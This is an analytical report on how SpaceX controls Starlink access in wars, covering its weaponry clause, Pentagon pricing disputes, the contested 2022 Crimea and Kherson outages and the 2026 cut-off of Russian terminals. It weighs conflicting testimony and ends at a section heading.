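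Shotwell had objected that Ukraine was using a humanitarian service to fight. Musk made a slightly different complaint three years later, in March 2026. According to News Times (2026), he wrote that putting Starlink in weapon systems broke the terms of service and that military users should use Starshield instead.

The Pentagon's 2023 contract gave Ukraine's service more secure funding. The Pentagon withheld the cost and terms, citing operational security, so it is unclear whether SpaceX gave up any right to refuse particular missions. American officials evidently worried about such refusals. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, told reporters in September 2023 that the military needed "some assurances" that commercial services would be available in wartime. Copp writes that until the Crimea refusal, military buyers had not focused on whether contracts should mention combat. Andrew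 Hunter, who oversaw Air Force purchasing, said he expected that anything the service bought could support combat. A written commitment to that effect would be safer with a supplier whose standard terms mention weaponry.

Ukraine's current Starshield contract, which Germany reportedly pays for until April 2027, is not public either. It is unclear whether SpaceX's legal customer is Germany, Ukraine or the US government. If Germany signed the contract, it might be able to demand the service it paid for, or it might have accepted terms as one-sided as those for households.

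| Arrangement | Who pays | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Starlink service | The customer | The full terms |
| Starlink for US civilian agencies | The agency | Prices and most terms |
| Early service in Ukraine, 2022 | SpaceX and other donors | Shotwell's description of the agreement |
| Pentagon contract for Ukraine, 2023 | The Pentagon | That the contract exists |
| Ukraine's current Starshield service | Reportedly Germany | A reported end date |

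### American attack drones over Iran

More is publicly known about a price dispute between SpaceX and the Pentagon. In the war against Iran that began in February 2026, US forces used LUCAS, a cheap drone that connected through SpaceX's network and can circle over an area before it dives and explodes. *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war* (Jeans, 2026) draws on Pentagon documents and two people familiar with the matter. It reports that within weeks of the first strikes, SpaceX executives complained that the military was paying about $5,000 per terminal for a service worth closer to $25,000.

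SpaceX and the Pentagon disagreed about whether to count a LUCAS as an aircraft. According to the Reuters account quoted in TWZ's *Cost To Link LUCAS Kamikaze Drones To Starlink*, SpaceX argued that the drones flew under conditions that fitted its aviation plan better than its cheaper plans for land or mobile use. The Pentagon replied that $25,000 was a monthly fee for aircraft, while a LUCAS needed the connection for minutes or hours. At that rate, the connection would cost $250 an hour for an aircraft that flies 100 hours a month and $5,000 an hour for a drone that explodes after five hours. Quartz (2026) reports that the Pentagon eventually agreed to pay, and the Latin Times reports that this nearly doubled the cost of each drone.

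Musk called the Reuters report false. In posts quoted in IBTimes UK's *'It's a Direct Violation of Terms of Service'*, he wrote that the drones' manufacturer had wrongly used the civilian system instead of Starshield. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also rejected the story and praised the two sides' "close, effective collaboration". But Tangermann points out in *Elon Musk Furious at Starlink Being Used for American Suicide Drones* that Musk's denial confirmed there had been a conflict over how the drones were connecting.

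A different version appeared in November. *Iran used SpaceX's Starlink to command its forces and oversee drone attacks* (Ma, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that Musk was angry because the Pentagon had used a Starshield subscription meant for land use on a flying drone. If the Post's sources are right, the drones were on the military service and the Pentagon had only bought the wrong plan. But if Musk's own version is right, the manufacturer put civilian terminals on a weapon, which also broke the rule on aircraft, and SpaceX could have disconnected them without notice.

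SpaceX's published prices don't show whether Musk's version is true. The September 2025 list for government buyers includes a civilian mobile plan at $62,267 a year, or about $5,190 a month. That is close to what the military was reportedly paying, which fits his version, but Starshield may have a land plan at a similar price. The $25,000 rate is more than twice the highest on the list, about $10,080 a month for aircraft, so it probably comes from Starshield's unpublished prices whichever version is true. Knowing which satellites the terminals used would not settle the question either, because, as Babel notes, Starshield terminals can also use ordinary Starlink satellites.

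None of these accounts mentions SpaceX disconnecting a LUCAS. SpaceX asked for more money and got it, which suggests that it did not object in principle to a weapon using its satellites. The higher price would have amounted to a refusal only if the Pentagon had been unable or unwilling to pay it.

A poorer army might have to stop flying. If each new terminal needs its own connection fee, a campaign that uses up 1,000 terminals in three months would cost $5 million in fees at the lower LUCAS rate and $25 million at the higher one. Nobody has reported that Ukraine pays either rate. A high price also affects cheap drones most, since an extra $20,000 hardly matters on a missile that costs a million. It is as blunt as a speed cap, but it lets the army decide which strikes are worth the money.

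The quarrel became public as SpaceX was preparing to list its shares on the stock market at a reported valuation of $2 trillion. Tangermann thought the quarrel could send investors a mixed signal, and IBTimes UK also discussed their likely reaction, but neither quotes a filing to investors about military use. Such a filing would be better evidence than Musk's posts, because a company can be liable to investors for false statements in it.

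### The request for service inside Russia

In the summer of 2026, Ukraine tried to get Starlink service for its drones over Russia as well as over occupied territory. *Moscow views SpaceX's Starlink as a grave threat* (Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley, 2026) reports that Zelensky asked President Donald Trump for help on 28 July. One aim was to hit Russian ballistic missile launchers when they drive out to fire, because launchers, like trucks, move too much to be targeted with stored coordinates. Russia fired nearly 70 ballistic missiles at Ukraine in the first ten days of August, and Ukraine intercepted one, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Musk opposes allowing Ukraine to use Starlink for strikes on Russia* (2026).

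Trump did not commit himself at the July meeting. On 22 August, Zelensky said Ukraine's defence ministry had told him that Musk had already approved the plan and that only Trump's approval was missing. Zelensky said he had persuaded Trump and agreed on funding with European Union leaders, and then learned that Musk had not approved it. Trump complained that Zelensky had "kind of tricked him".

According to Zelensky, Musk objected that such strikes would be an escalation. The Financial Times reported on 30 August that Musk was open to the idea if the White House approved, but three people told the Kyiv Independent that he was still against it. One said he wanted "a deal in this war, not escalation". SpaceX also had to consider the risk to its satellites. Mascaro and colleagues mention intelligence findings from two NATO countries, which suspect that Russia is developing a weapon to destroy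 Starlink satellites with clouds of shrapnel.

A Ukrainian official told the Kyiv Independent that Musk's representatives said the Trump administration should decide, while the administration said SpaceX should. Ukraine was therefore unsure whom to persuade, and neither SpaceX nor the White House had to take responsibility for the refusal.

Nobody in these accounts mentions the weaponry clause. By then Ukrainian crews had been using the network for months to strike targets in occupied territory, so Musk was almost certainly objecting to where weapons would be used rather than to weapons as such. The ordinary terms would support that objection, because section 8.4 allows customers to use the service only at the location in their order or wherever else SpaceX authorises.

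The episode is also hard to reconcile with Musk's later claim that the US government decides any limits on Starshield. If the government alone decided, Trump's agreement should have been enough, but Zelensky's account suggests that SpaceX could also refuse. However, the request may have concerned ordinary Starlink, which SpaceX controls, or Trump may have agreed to less than Zelensky thought.

### Whether SpaceX applies the clause evenly

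SpaceX has applied the weaponry clause very differently to different users, rather than disconnecting every terminal it found on a weapon. American attack drones kept flying, at a higher price for the service. Ukrainian drones could strike in occupied territory but not in Russia. In February 2026, SpaceX cut off the terminals Russian forces were using in Ukraine.

According to the Post's sources, cited by Ma, a classified Pentagon report found that Iran's forces had also used Starlink, without authorisation, to command troops and oversee one-way drone attacks. The Pentagon's press secretary told Fortune that the department was not aware of such a report. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a base in Kuwait. Within hours, the sources said, SpaceX began to require identity checks for aircraft flying faster than 100 mph. Its 100 mph limit on ordinary mobile plans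 dates from the same day and may be related, although Ma does not connect the two.

SpaceX later tightened its sales network and paused a scheme that let its resellers supply other resellers. It could have stopped the military use by switching off every terminal in Iran, but that would also have cut off dissidents and ordinary Iranians who were using them to get around government censorship.

Enforcement is probably uneven in part because some misuse is harder to detect. The kits that SpaceX disabled in Myanmar were near suspected scam centres, according to a company statement reposted in wxplink's *Starlink’s Commitment to Compliance & Misuse Prevention*, so SpaceX could identify them by location. An Iranian officer's terminal in Tehran may look just like a student's, and the Post's sources thought it nearly impossible to keep publicly sold terminals out of the hands of America's adversaries.

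SpaceX also has a reasonable defence. Russian and Iranian forces had no right to use the service for any purpose, while the Pentagon and Ukraine have contracts that may allow its use with weapons. The company could therefore be treating each user as that user's contract requires. Only the contracts could confirm this, and they are secret.

The published clause is a poor guide to which drones SpaceX will disconnect. Its sentence about weaponry was the same in 2023 and 2026. In February 2023, Shotwell said the company had acted to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink with drones, but in the spring of 2026, Azov's crews were flying Hornets with Starlink terminals deep into occupied territory.

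## Conflicting testimony about Crimea and Kherson in 2022

Ukrainian forces lost Starlink during an attack twice within about two weeks in September 2022, and people later traced each loss to a decision by Musk. The first attack was the naval drone raid on Sevastopol, the main port of Russian-occupied Crimea, on the night of 16 to 17 September. The second was a Ukrainian ground advance in the Kherson region, more than 200 km to the north. Press reports sometimes merge the two, but they involved different forces, and different people have described them. Musk says he refused service for the raid, while SpaceX disputes the report about Kherson.

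SpaceX had no military contract with Ukraine at the time, and nobody has published network logs for either event. Almost everything known about the two events comes from interviews, and many of the people involved spoke a year or more afterwards.

### Isaacson's story and his correction

On 7 September 2023, CNN and the Washington Post reported on an excerpt from Walter Isaacson's new biography of Musk. Isaacson had followed Musk for two years and said they were in contact during the raid. According to the excerpt's original wording, quoted by Snopes, Musk took charge during the evening, decided that allowing the attack "could be a disaster for the world", and secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast, after which the boats lost their connection and washed ashore.

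Musk objected the same day. In posts quoted in DW's *Ukraine* (2023), he wrote that the regions in question "were not activated" and that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything". He said he had refused an emergency request from government authorities to activate Starlink all the way to Sevastopol.

Isaacson then corrected his account twice (Hetzner, 2023, *Elon Musk’s biography author Walter Isaacson is already forced to correct one*). On 8 September he wrote that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed that coverage reached Crimea and had asked Musk to enable it. A day later he added that he had misunderstood his conversations with Musk and had mistakenly dated the policy to the night of the raid. He wrote that Musk "now says" the policy was already in force and the Ukrainians did not know about it. According to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*, Musk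 had texted Isaacson about the excerpt before the first correction.

In his correction, Isaacson replaced what he had understood Musk to mean in 2022 with what Musk told him in 2023, so the correction is not independent evidence of what happened. The new version may well be right, since a biographer can misunderstand a technical point and Musk was in a position to know. But Isaacson cited no engineer or network record in either post.

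The Washington Post's correction does not quite match Musk's version. It said that Musk had "already disabled" coverage within 100 km of the coast before the attack began, as quoted by The Daily Wire. That implies that someone at SpaceX had made a change earlier, whereas Musk had written that SpaceX deactivated nothing. On 12 September, Musk told a technology conference that the region around Crimea "was actually turned off" at the time, originally because of American sanctions, though he may have meant only that it was not on (The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk on Starlink Scandal*).

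The better support for Musk's version dates from October 2022, when Ian Bremmer, who heads the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, described a conversation with Musk from late September. According to a Business Insider report, as summarised by the Ukrainian media organisation IMI, Musk said that Ukraine's defence ministry had asked him to activate Starlink in Crimea and that he had refused because of the potential for escalation. Musk was therefore describing a refusal to activate the service within two weeks of the raid, a year before anyone accused him of switching anything off.

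Musk disputed Bremmer's account when it came out. Bremmer had written that Musk mentioned a recent talk with President Vladimir Putin. Musk replied, "No, it is not", and added that he had spoken to Putin only once, roughly 18 months earlier, about space (Fortune (2022)). He did not address the part about Crimea, which he confirmed the following year.

### The account from the bunker

The people who ran the raid told their side in interviews with Ukrainska Pravda in January 2024. SSU head Vasyl Maliuk, Vice Admiral Neizhpapa, digital minister Fedorov and the general known as Hunter followed the boats from a bunker. The early boats were unreliable, and some sank or blew up by themselves. Five were still heading for Sevastopol, each carrying 108 kg of TNT, when the operators lost contact. They were 70 km from the frigate Admiral Makarov, or an hour to an hour and a half away.

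A member of the team said that Musk had "disabled" the satellites. Fedorov tried to change Musk's mind and failed. Others appealed to their American contacts, who answered that SpaceX was a private firm and they could not pressure it. The team then tried to bring the boats home, and two returned.

Ukrainska Pravda's interviews do not establish that Musk deliberately switched the service off, although Euromaidan Press presented them as proof. The people in the bunker could see when the signal stopped, but they could not see SpaceX's network. An operator sees the same frozen picture whether a boat has just crossed an existing coverage boundary or an engineer has just cut the service. Ukrainska Pravda's article describes the failure both as a deliberate shutdown and, further down, as the result of Musk's "refusal to enable" the satellites in Crimea.

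Kyrylo Budanov, who ran Ukraine's Defence Intelligence, the agency behind the rival Magura boats, was more cautious. In September 2023 he confirmed that Starlink had not worked near Crimea for a time and said that his people "immediately realized that there was simply no coverage there", according to Pennington and Lyngaas, in *Starlink in use on ‘all front lines,’ Ukraine spy chief says*. In Telishevska's fuller account of the remarks, *Budanov confirmed that for some time Starlink did not work near Crimea*, he also said that his agency had used "certain techniques" of its own in the area, and that he personally doubted whether Musk had pressed some "mythical buttons" to stop anything.

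Budanov is the nearest thing to an independent witness, because he led a different agency and seems to have been relying on its own experience. He also had a reason to be polite to SpaceX, since he said in the same speech that the whole front line was using Starlink. His statement that coverage was missing "for a certain time" complicates every account, because it implies that SpaceX switched coverage on at some point, and perhaps off before that, but he gave no dates.

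His colleague Vadym Skibitskyi would not confirm that the raid had taken place. He told Ukrainian television that somebody should appoint a group to find out what had happened, and recalled that there had been many misunderstandings and technical problems with Starlink early in the war (Mazurenko (2023), in *Ukrainian Defence Intelligence believes that information about Musk and Starlink's work on*).

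One piece of physical evidence is an uncrewed boat that turned up in September 2022 on a beach in Omega Bay, just outside the entrance to Sevastopol harbour (Naval News' *Ukraine’s New Weapon To Strike Russian Navy In Sevastopol* (2022)). Pictures of it were circulating by 21 September. The Maritime Executive's *Mysterious Uncrewed Vessel Washes Up in Russian-Occupied Crimea* describes a camera, a laser rangefinder and a flat panel on the stern that analysts thought might be a satellite antenna. Euromaidan Press identifies the boat as one from the failed raid.

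The find makes it very likely that a raid took place and that at least one boat reached the shore without exploding, but it is weak evidence about the cause. Wind and current could easily carry a boat 70 km in four days, which takes a speed of less than 1 km/h. The boat might also have kept running on its last heading until it ran out of fuel.

### Where each version puts the boats

The competing accounts imply different patterns of lost contact. If engineers switched off a whole zone during the raid, every boat inside it would have lost contact at the same moment. If the boundary already existed, boats travelling in a loose group would have lost contact one after another as they reached it, at roughly the same distance from land.

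| Version | Where contact ends | When contact ends | Change to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaacson's first account | Anywhere within 100 km of the coast | All boats at once | During the raid |
| The Washington Post's correction | At a line about 100 km from the coast | Each boat as it arrives | At some earlier date |
| Musk's posts | At the edge of active coverage | Each boat as it arrives | None |

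The distance reported from the bunker fits Isaacson's first account better than the correction. Sevastopol lies on the coast, so a boat 70 km from a frigate there is no more than about 70 km from land. If service ended 100 km from the coast, the operators should have lost the boat at least 30 km earlier. Ukrainska Pravda's figures imply a speed of 47 to 70 km/h, so the boats would have travelled for another 25 to 40 minutes where they supposedly had no service.

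The discrepancy may be even larger. Crimea's western cape, Tarkhankut, is about 110 km north-west of Sevastopol and extends towards Odesa. Boats taking a direct route from the Odesa coast would have come within 100 km of the cape while still more than 200 km from Sevastopol. Even boats that swung far out to sea would have crossed the 100 km line before getting within 70 km of Sevastopol.

Either the participants' figure of 70 km is wrong, or Isaacson's figure of 100 km is wrong, or SpaceX cut the service during the raid. The participants were recalling a tense night sixteen months later, and one of them gave a round number. Isaacson used the same figure in both versions of the story, and he has admitted that he misunderstood part of it. Musk mentioned no distance in his posts. If the real edge of coverage was some 70 km off Sevastopol, boats approaching from the open sea would have reached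 it about where the participants say they did. SpaceX also manages coverage in hexagonal cells, so the edge would be jagged.

It is also unclear how the boats lost their connection. The participant describes one sudden cut, which would fit a switch-off, but boats travelling close together could also lose their connections within a minute or two of each other by crossing a coverage boundary.

The participants do not explain how two of the boats came back, though an operator cannot steer a boat home without a link. If the group was strung out, the leading boats may have crossed a boundary and lost their link while the operators could still turn the others round. That would be more consistent with a boundary than with a switch-off across the whole zone. But the boats may also have had another radio or an onboard fallback that sent them home.

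A simpler test is whether a Ukrainian terminal had ever worked inside the disputed zone, and no participant mentions an earlier trip on which one did. They clearly expected coverage, since they sent the boats, but they may have assumed it because service was good elsewhere. An existing boundary seems more likely than a switch-off that night, given Budanov's remarks and what Musk told Bremmer in 2022. The 70 km figure is the main evidence against that conclusion, but it is too unreliable to overturn it.

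### A switch-off, a refusal and an unknown boundary

Musk thanked Isaacson for the correction and wrote that "the onus is meaningfully different" if he had refused a request than if he had changed the network to thwart Ukraine (Sharma (2023), in *At no point did I or anyone at SpaceX promise coverage over*). He has a point about the night itself, because someone who declines an unexpected request to extend a service has not sabotaged an attack that was relying on them.

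But the distinction depends on when and why SpaceX drew the boundary. If sanctions were the reason SpaceX never activated service in Crimea, the boundary had nothing to do with naval drones. If Musk had it drawn in early September because he had heard about the boats, he blocked the raid as deliberately as if he had waited for them to set out. Isaacson's second post slightly supports the latter, because it describes a policy of not allowing Starlink to be used for an attack on Crimea, and a company merely obeying sanctions would not need a policy about attacks.

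Musk brought up sanctions five days after his first posts. *Musk says he didn't turn on Starlink near Crimea* (Court, 2023) quotes him as saying that SpaceX is not allowed to turn on the connection in a sanctioned country "without explicit government approval". Snopes asked the US Treasury whether this was correct and had received no answer when it published. Sanctions on Crimea would explain the lack of service in Sevastopol. They explain less well the lack of service 70 or 100 km offshore, since territorial waters end about 22 km from the coast, though SpaceX may have preferred a wide margin.

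Both explanations can be true. Sanctions would explain why the service was already off, and fear of escalation would explain why Musk left it off when Ukraine asked him to turn it on.

It also mattered that the crew did not know where the boundary was. Operators who know they will lose the link 70 km out can add another means of communication, program the last leg or call off the raid. The Ukrainians added other channels within weeks. Musk wrote that nobody at SpaceX had ever promised coverage over Crimea, but he did not say that anyone had told Ukraine where coverage ended. He also complained that Ukraine had not warned him of the raid. Each side had reasons for secrecy. Ukraine would not have wanted to share its plan with a foreign company, and the Russian navy could have read any map of the boundary that SpaceX published.

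In every version, Ukraine asked for a connection that night and Musk refused. The New York Times, as quoted by Snopes, treated Musk's posts as acknowledging that he had decided to prevent the attack. That is enough to make the raid a case of provider veto, however the boats first lost their signal.

### Musk's reasons, and the people he spoke to

Isaacson wrote that Musk acted out of an acute fear that Russia would answer an attack on Crimea with nuclear weapons. Musk spoke of a "mini-Pearl Harbor". In his posts, he wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war".

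*'How am I in this war?'* (Lyngaas, 2023) summarises the messages between Musk and Fedorov as given in the biography. Fedorov described what the boats could do and appealed to Musk as a man who was changing the world through technology. Musk replied that the design impressed him but he would not turn on coverage, because Ukraine was "going too far and inviting strategic defeat". His reason concerned Ukraine's strategy as much as nuclear war. Musk also told Isaacson that he had never meant Starlink for wars and drone strikes, a complaint that Shotwell made publicly a few months later.

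According to Isaacson, Musk spoke by phone with Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser; General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer; and the Russian ambassador in Washington. The Daily Beast reports that Isaacson also describes the ambassador warning Musk that an attack on Crimea would lead to a nuclear response. The ambassador had an obvious interest in making that threat sound convincing, since Musk controlled the satellite connection.

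Lyngaas does not say in the summary what Sullivan or Milley advised, or whether Musk spoke to them before he refused. If the calls came afterwards, they could not have influenced his decision, though they could have led him to reverse it. Musk said at the conference that he would have switched on service in Crimea if the president had directed him to, and that no such request came. The participants in the bunker said that American officials had declined to press a private firm. The two accounts are consistent, although they come from opposite sides of the dispute. The US government left the decision to Musk, who says he would have deferred to the government. Ukraine faced a similar situation in the summer of 2026, when SpaceX and the White House each referred its request to the other.

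Six weeks after the raid, Ukrainian boats reached Sevastopol and damaged the Admiral Makarov. No nuclear attack followed, but that alone does not show whether the refusal was wise.

### The reported shutdown near Kherson

On 25 July 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had ordered working Starlink coverage to be cut in areas that included Kherson. Three people familiar with the order said he gave it to Michael Nicolls, a senior engineer at SpaceX's offices in California. One of them recalled Nicolls telling colleagues, "We have to do this." The Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025) reprints the investigation.

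Staff then deactivated at least a hundred terminals, and hexagonal cells went dark on the company's internal map. The order also affected other areas Russia had seized, including part of the Donetsk region.

Four other people described the effects of the failure: a Ukrainian military official, an adviser to the armed forces, and two people who experienced it near the front lines. They said soldiers panicked, surveillance drones lost their connection, and long-range artillery units that relied on Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets. The official and the adviser said that as a result, Ukrainian troops failed to surround a Russian position in Beryslav, a town east of the city of Kherson. Five people told Reuters that Ukrainian officials made anxious calls to the Pentagon, which had little information to give them.

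IMI put the number of terminals in Ukraine at over 12,000 in the autumn of 2022, so the order to disconnect a hundred would have affected roughly one in 120. But one terminal at the front can serve a command post or an artillery battery, and Ukrainian units near Beryslav may have lost most of theirs at once.

The shutdown's effect on the battle is harder to judge, because encirclements fail for many reasons and an officer whose operation stalled may prefer to blame the satellite provider. Only the official and the adviser connect the shutdown to Beryslav. Ukraine still took the town and the city of Kherson, in November 2022 according to Zadorozhnyy's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. If the shutdown saved the Russian position, it did so for about six weeks, though Russian troops who would otherwise have been trapped may have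 escaped in that time.

Reuters interviewed more than three dozen people for its investigation of Starlink's wider role in armed conflict, but the claim that Musk gave the order depends on three of them, all anonymous. Reuters does not say whether any of the three heard the order from Musk directly. Their account is still stronger evidence about the network than anyone has offered for Crimea, because they describe events inside SpaceX, while the Crimea participants could see only what was on their screens.

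A SpaceX spokesperson called the reporting "inaccurate" but did not name an error or answer a long list of questions. Musk and Nicolls did not respond. In March 2025, before the report came out, Musk had written of cutting off Ukraine that "we would never do such a thing", and that Starlink "will never turn off its terminals". The first remark conflicts with what the three people described, and the second is a promise about the future. Zelensky's office and Ukraine's defence ministry did not respond either. They still needed SpaceX and had little to gain from quarrelling with it publicly over a three-year-old outage.

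All three sources believed Musk feared a nuclear response to Ukraine's advance. They based this on worries he voiced later, so the motive is less certain than in the Crimea case, where he has stated it himself. One source dated the shutdown to 30 September 2022, the day Putin proclaimed the annexation of Kherson, Donetsk and two other Ukrainian regions. The other two placed it around that date. The timing is consistent with the nuclear explanation, since Russia could now call an attack on Kherson an attack on its own territory, but Reuters found no clear account of what prompted the order.

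A former White House staffer told Reuters that some senior American officials shared Musk's concern. There is no sign that Musk asked any of them first, and Reuters could not establish whether the White House or the Pentagon spoke to him afterwards.

### A boundary the front had crossed

The failures near Kherson could also have happened without anyone ordering a shutdown. SpaceX did not want Russian troops to use Starlink, so it had reason to withhold service in occupied territory. A coverage boundary along the front line works well while the front is static, but Ukrainian troops who advance past it lose service until SpaceX moves it.

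In early October 2022 the Financial Times reported "catastrophic" outages at the front. According to IMI, this led to speculation that SpaceX had cut off Russian-held areas, perhaps to keep Russian forces off the network. Musk said battlefield conditions were classified and declined to discuss them. Skibitskyi's remark about early misunderstandings would also be consistent with that explanation.

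As with the boats, the two explanations predict different patterns of outages. A boundary that lags behind the front would disconnect units one at a time as they advanced, while those that stayed in place would keep service. An order to cut coverage would disconnect units that had not moved. The people who spoke to Reuters described a sudden blackout, and those who described the order said working cells went dark. If they are right, a lagging boundary cannot explain the event near Beryslav, though it may well explain some of the other outages the Financial Times reported the following week.

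Bremmer said something similar almost two years before Reuters did, in the video commentary *Elon Musk's Starlink cutoff controversy*. He said that Musk's restrictions had covered south-east Ukraine as well as Crimea and had stopped some of the fighting there. He was discussing Isaacson's book, so he may have been repeating it rather than adding something Musk had told him.

### Which records would settle it

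On Crimea, the Ukrainian participants and Musk agree that the boats had no Starlink connection for the last part of the route, that Ukraine asked for one during the night, and that Musk refused. They disagree about whether the boats had a working connection in those waters until he intervened. On Kherson, hardly anyone doubts that units lost service, because the press reported failures at the front within days. The dispute is over whether Musk ordered the outage, and SpaceX has not said what it thinks caused it.

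SpaceX could answer both questions with a log of changes to its coverage map. Any well-run network records who altered a setting and when. For Crimea, the log would show whether someone disabled cells off the coast on the evening of 16 September, earlier, or not at all. For Kherson, it would show whether someone switched off the cells around Beryslav at the end of the month, and on whose instruction.

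Ukraine may have its own evidence about the raid. The SSU and the navy studied data from the two boats that returned, and the bunker presumably has a record of all five boats' positions. These data could show whether the boats lost contact at the same second in different places, which would mean somebody switched off service in the area, or at different times along one line, which would mean they reached an existing coverage boundary.

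The messages between Musk and Fedorov would also help. Court cites a Financial Times report that Musk gave them to Isaacson without permission, so at least three people have had copies. Their timestamps would show whether Fedorov wrote before or after the boats lost contact, and his wording would show whether he asked for service to be restored or extended.

American officials have not obtained these records, as far as the public knows. In September 2023 the Pentagon gave no details, citing operational security. Senate Armed Services Committee chair Jack Reed objected that no private citizen should have the last word on national security. Committee members Jeanne Shaheen and Elizabeth Warren planned to ask the defence secretary for details of Starlink's and Musk's work in Ukraine. But a congressional aide told Fortune (2023) that the committee was gathering information and had not opened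 a formal investigation.

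## The February 2026 cut-off of Russian terminals as a natural experiment

The disputes over Crimea and Kherson remain open because hardly anyone outside SpaceX could see what the network was doing. In February 2026, SpaceX openly disconnected the terminals that Russian forces were using in Ukraine, and this time outsiders could measure some of the results. The change was sudden and mostly affected one side, and analysts were already tracking Russian attacks and the front line. This makes the cut-off a natural experiment, in which observers can compare before and after even though nobody designed it as a test.

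### How Russian drones came to carry Starlink

Russian troops first used Starlink much as Ukrainian troops did, to send live drone video from the front to command posts. According to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026), commanders watched the video and directed individual soldiers by radio or text message. In Naber's *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline* (2026), a drone operator in Ukraine's Bureviy Brigade with the call sign Mustang says his side found terminals at "virtually every Russian position" along the line.

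Putting terminals on drones also gave Russia a cheap way to hit moving trucks behind the front. Before that, it could hit fixed targets there with glide bombs and ballistic missiles, but Ukraine could still supply whole brigades by road and rail. Russian forces tried fitting attack drones with mobile-phone modems and Ukrainian SIM cards. Ukraine responded by disabling SIM cards that moved at high speed, which was in effect a speed cap on the mobile network.

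In the autumn of 2025, Rubikon, a specialist drone unit of the Russian defence ministry, found that the Molniya-2, a cheap fixed-wing drone, worked better. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes the Molniya as made partly of plywood and foam, with an average range of 30 km. With a Starlink terminal, an extra engine and more batteries, it could hunt vehicles 20 to 80 km behind Ukrainian lines. Azov's crews were making similar changes to the Hornet that winter.

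The BM-35, a larger attack drone that flies at 150 to 200 km/h, came next. Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian defence ministry adviser, first recorded one using Starlink on 15 January 2026, and put its range at up to 500 km.

That same month, Russian drones began attacking vehicles on the E-50 highway between Pokrovsk and Pavlohrad, a main supply route for Ukrainian forces in the east. On 30 January, Rubikon published footage of dozens of strikes on and around the road. The targets included trucks, fuel tankers, a locomotive and a bus, and Rubikon claimed to have hit them 26 to more than 70 km from the front.

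Accounts differ on which attack led Kyiv to ask SpaceX for help. Babel, summarising an article in The Atlantic, points to a BM-35 drone that flew over Kyiv's government district in late January, so low that officials on the seventh floor of the cabinet building saw it pass their windows. It crashed into a neighbouring building and hurt nobody. The Insider's *No connection* names a strike on a passenger train in the Kharkiv region on 27 January, which killed six people, including one serviceman. It is uncertain whether Starlink was used in the train attack, as Beskrestnov thought the drones had probably used a mesh network, or possibly Starlink.

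On 29 January, Fedorov, by then Ukraine's defence minister, announced that he had contacted SpaceX. Two years earlier he had warned that cutting off Starlink near the front would be "catastrophic" for Ukraine's own drones. Both armies used Starlink in the same places, so a geofence around the fighting would have disconnected both.

### From speed cap to whitelist

SpaceX started with a speed cap, which it could apply without knowing who owned a terminal. In Militarnyi's *Defense Ministry Adviser*, Beskrestnov calls the cap a temporary "emergency" measure that a more carefully designed system would replace.

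The reported speed limit varies. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, gives 75 km/h and credits the Ukrainian military outlet ArmyInform. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, gives about 75 to 90 km/h. *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) gives 90 km/h. Meduza gives the same figure and adds that a terminal restarted only after exceeding the limit for two minutes. The reports may differ because SpaceX adjusted the limit, or because users guessed it from the speeds at which their terminals failed. The difference hardly matters for a BM-35, which at 150 km/h would exceed all of these limits and cover only 5 km in those two minutes. It matters more for a car on an open road. Ukrainian forces could keep flying because special accounts exempted some of their terminals from the limit.

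On 2 February, Fedorov announced a cabinet resolution that allowed only registered terminals to operate in Ukraine. The defence ministry would collect the registrations, and SpaceX would disconnect all other terminals. A source told The Atlantic that SpaceX wrote the whitelist software in about a day, after its leadership told the team to "take off the gloves". The same source called this a political decision by Musk and said that people inside the company were unsure of his motive.

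Sources also disagree about when Russian forces lost service. The Institute for the Study of War dates the block to 1 February, Ukrainian military intelligence to 2 February, Naber to 4 February, and OSW (2026), a research centre in Warsaw, to 5 February. Most of these dates seem to mark different steps in the cut-off. Musk confirmed the first restrictions on 1 February, the government announced the whitelist on 2 February, and Fedorov confirmed on 5 February that Russian terminals no longer worked. An officer of the 12th Azov Brigade, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian brigades detail Starlink crackdown*, said that Russian terminals began to fail on the evening of 4 February, and internet traffic data support that date.

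### Ukrainian users cut off by mistake

Ukrainians had very little time to register their terminals. According to *How to complete Starlink verification*, a Q&A from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, the first batch covered terminals whose details had arrived by the end of 3 February. An officer who sent the details the next morning could lose service that evening and wait up to 48 hours to get it back. Users could not check whether a terminal was on the list, which SpaceX updated once a day.

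Many Ukrainian units lost their connection. Kyiv Post's *Musk Shuts Down Russian Army Starlink Terminals in Ukraine* reports that failures were possibly most common in the National Guard, the Territorial Defence and volunteer groups, which depended more on terminals from private donors. Some soldiers feared that registration was a first step towards the army taking terminals they had bought themselves. Beskrestnov promised that nobody would take them, apologised for the trouble and asked units to send their details faster.

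Civilians had to register in person at a government service centre and, if they owned several terminals, bring all of them. Russian strikes on the power grid had left most centres running on backup electricity, and queues formed early in the morning. Registration might not restore full service. *Countering russian drones*, a notice from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, says that terminals can be used "without restrictions" after verification, but also that approved terminals will work only when stationary or moving slowly.

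Beskrestnov said the cut-off had caused no serious problems for Ukrainian forces, but he was responsible for the programme and had reason to play down its failures. OSW reports that the vast majority of users had registered in time. Nobody has published how many Ukrainian units lost service, how long their outages lasted or how many missions they had to cancel. These outages also complicate the experiment, because the cut-off weakened both sides for a few days, though not equally.

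### The fall in traffic

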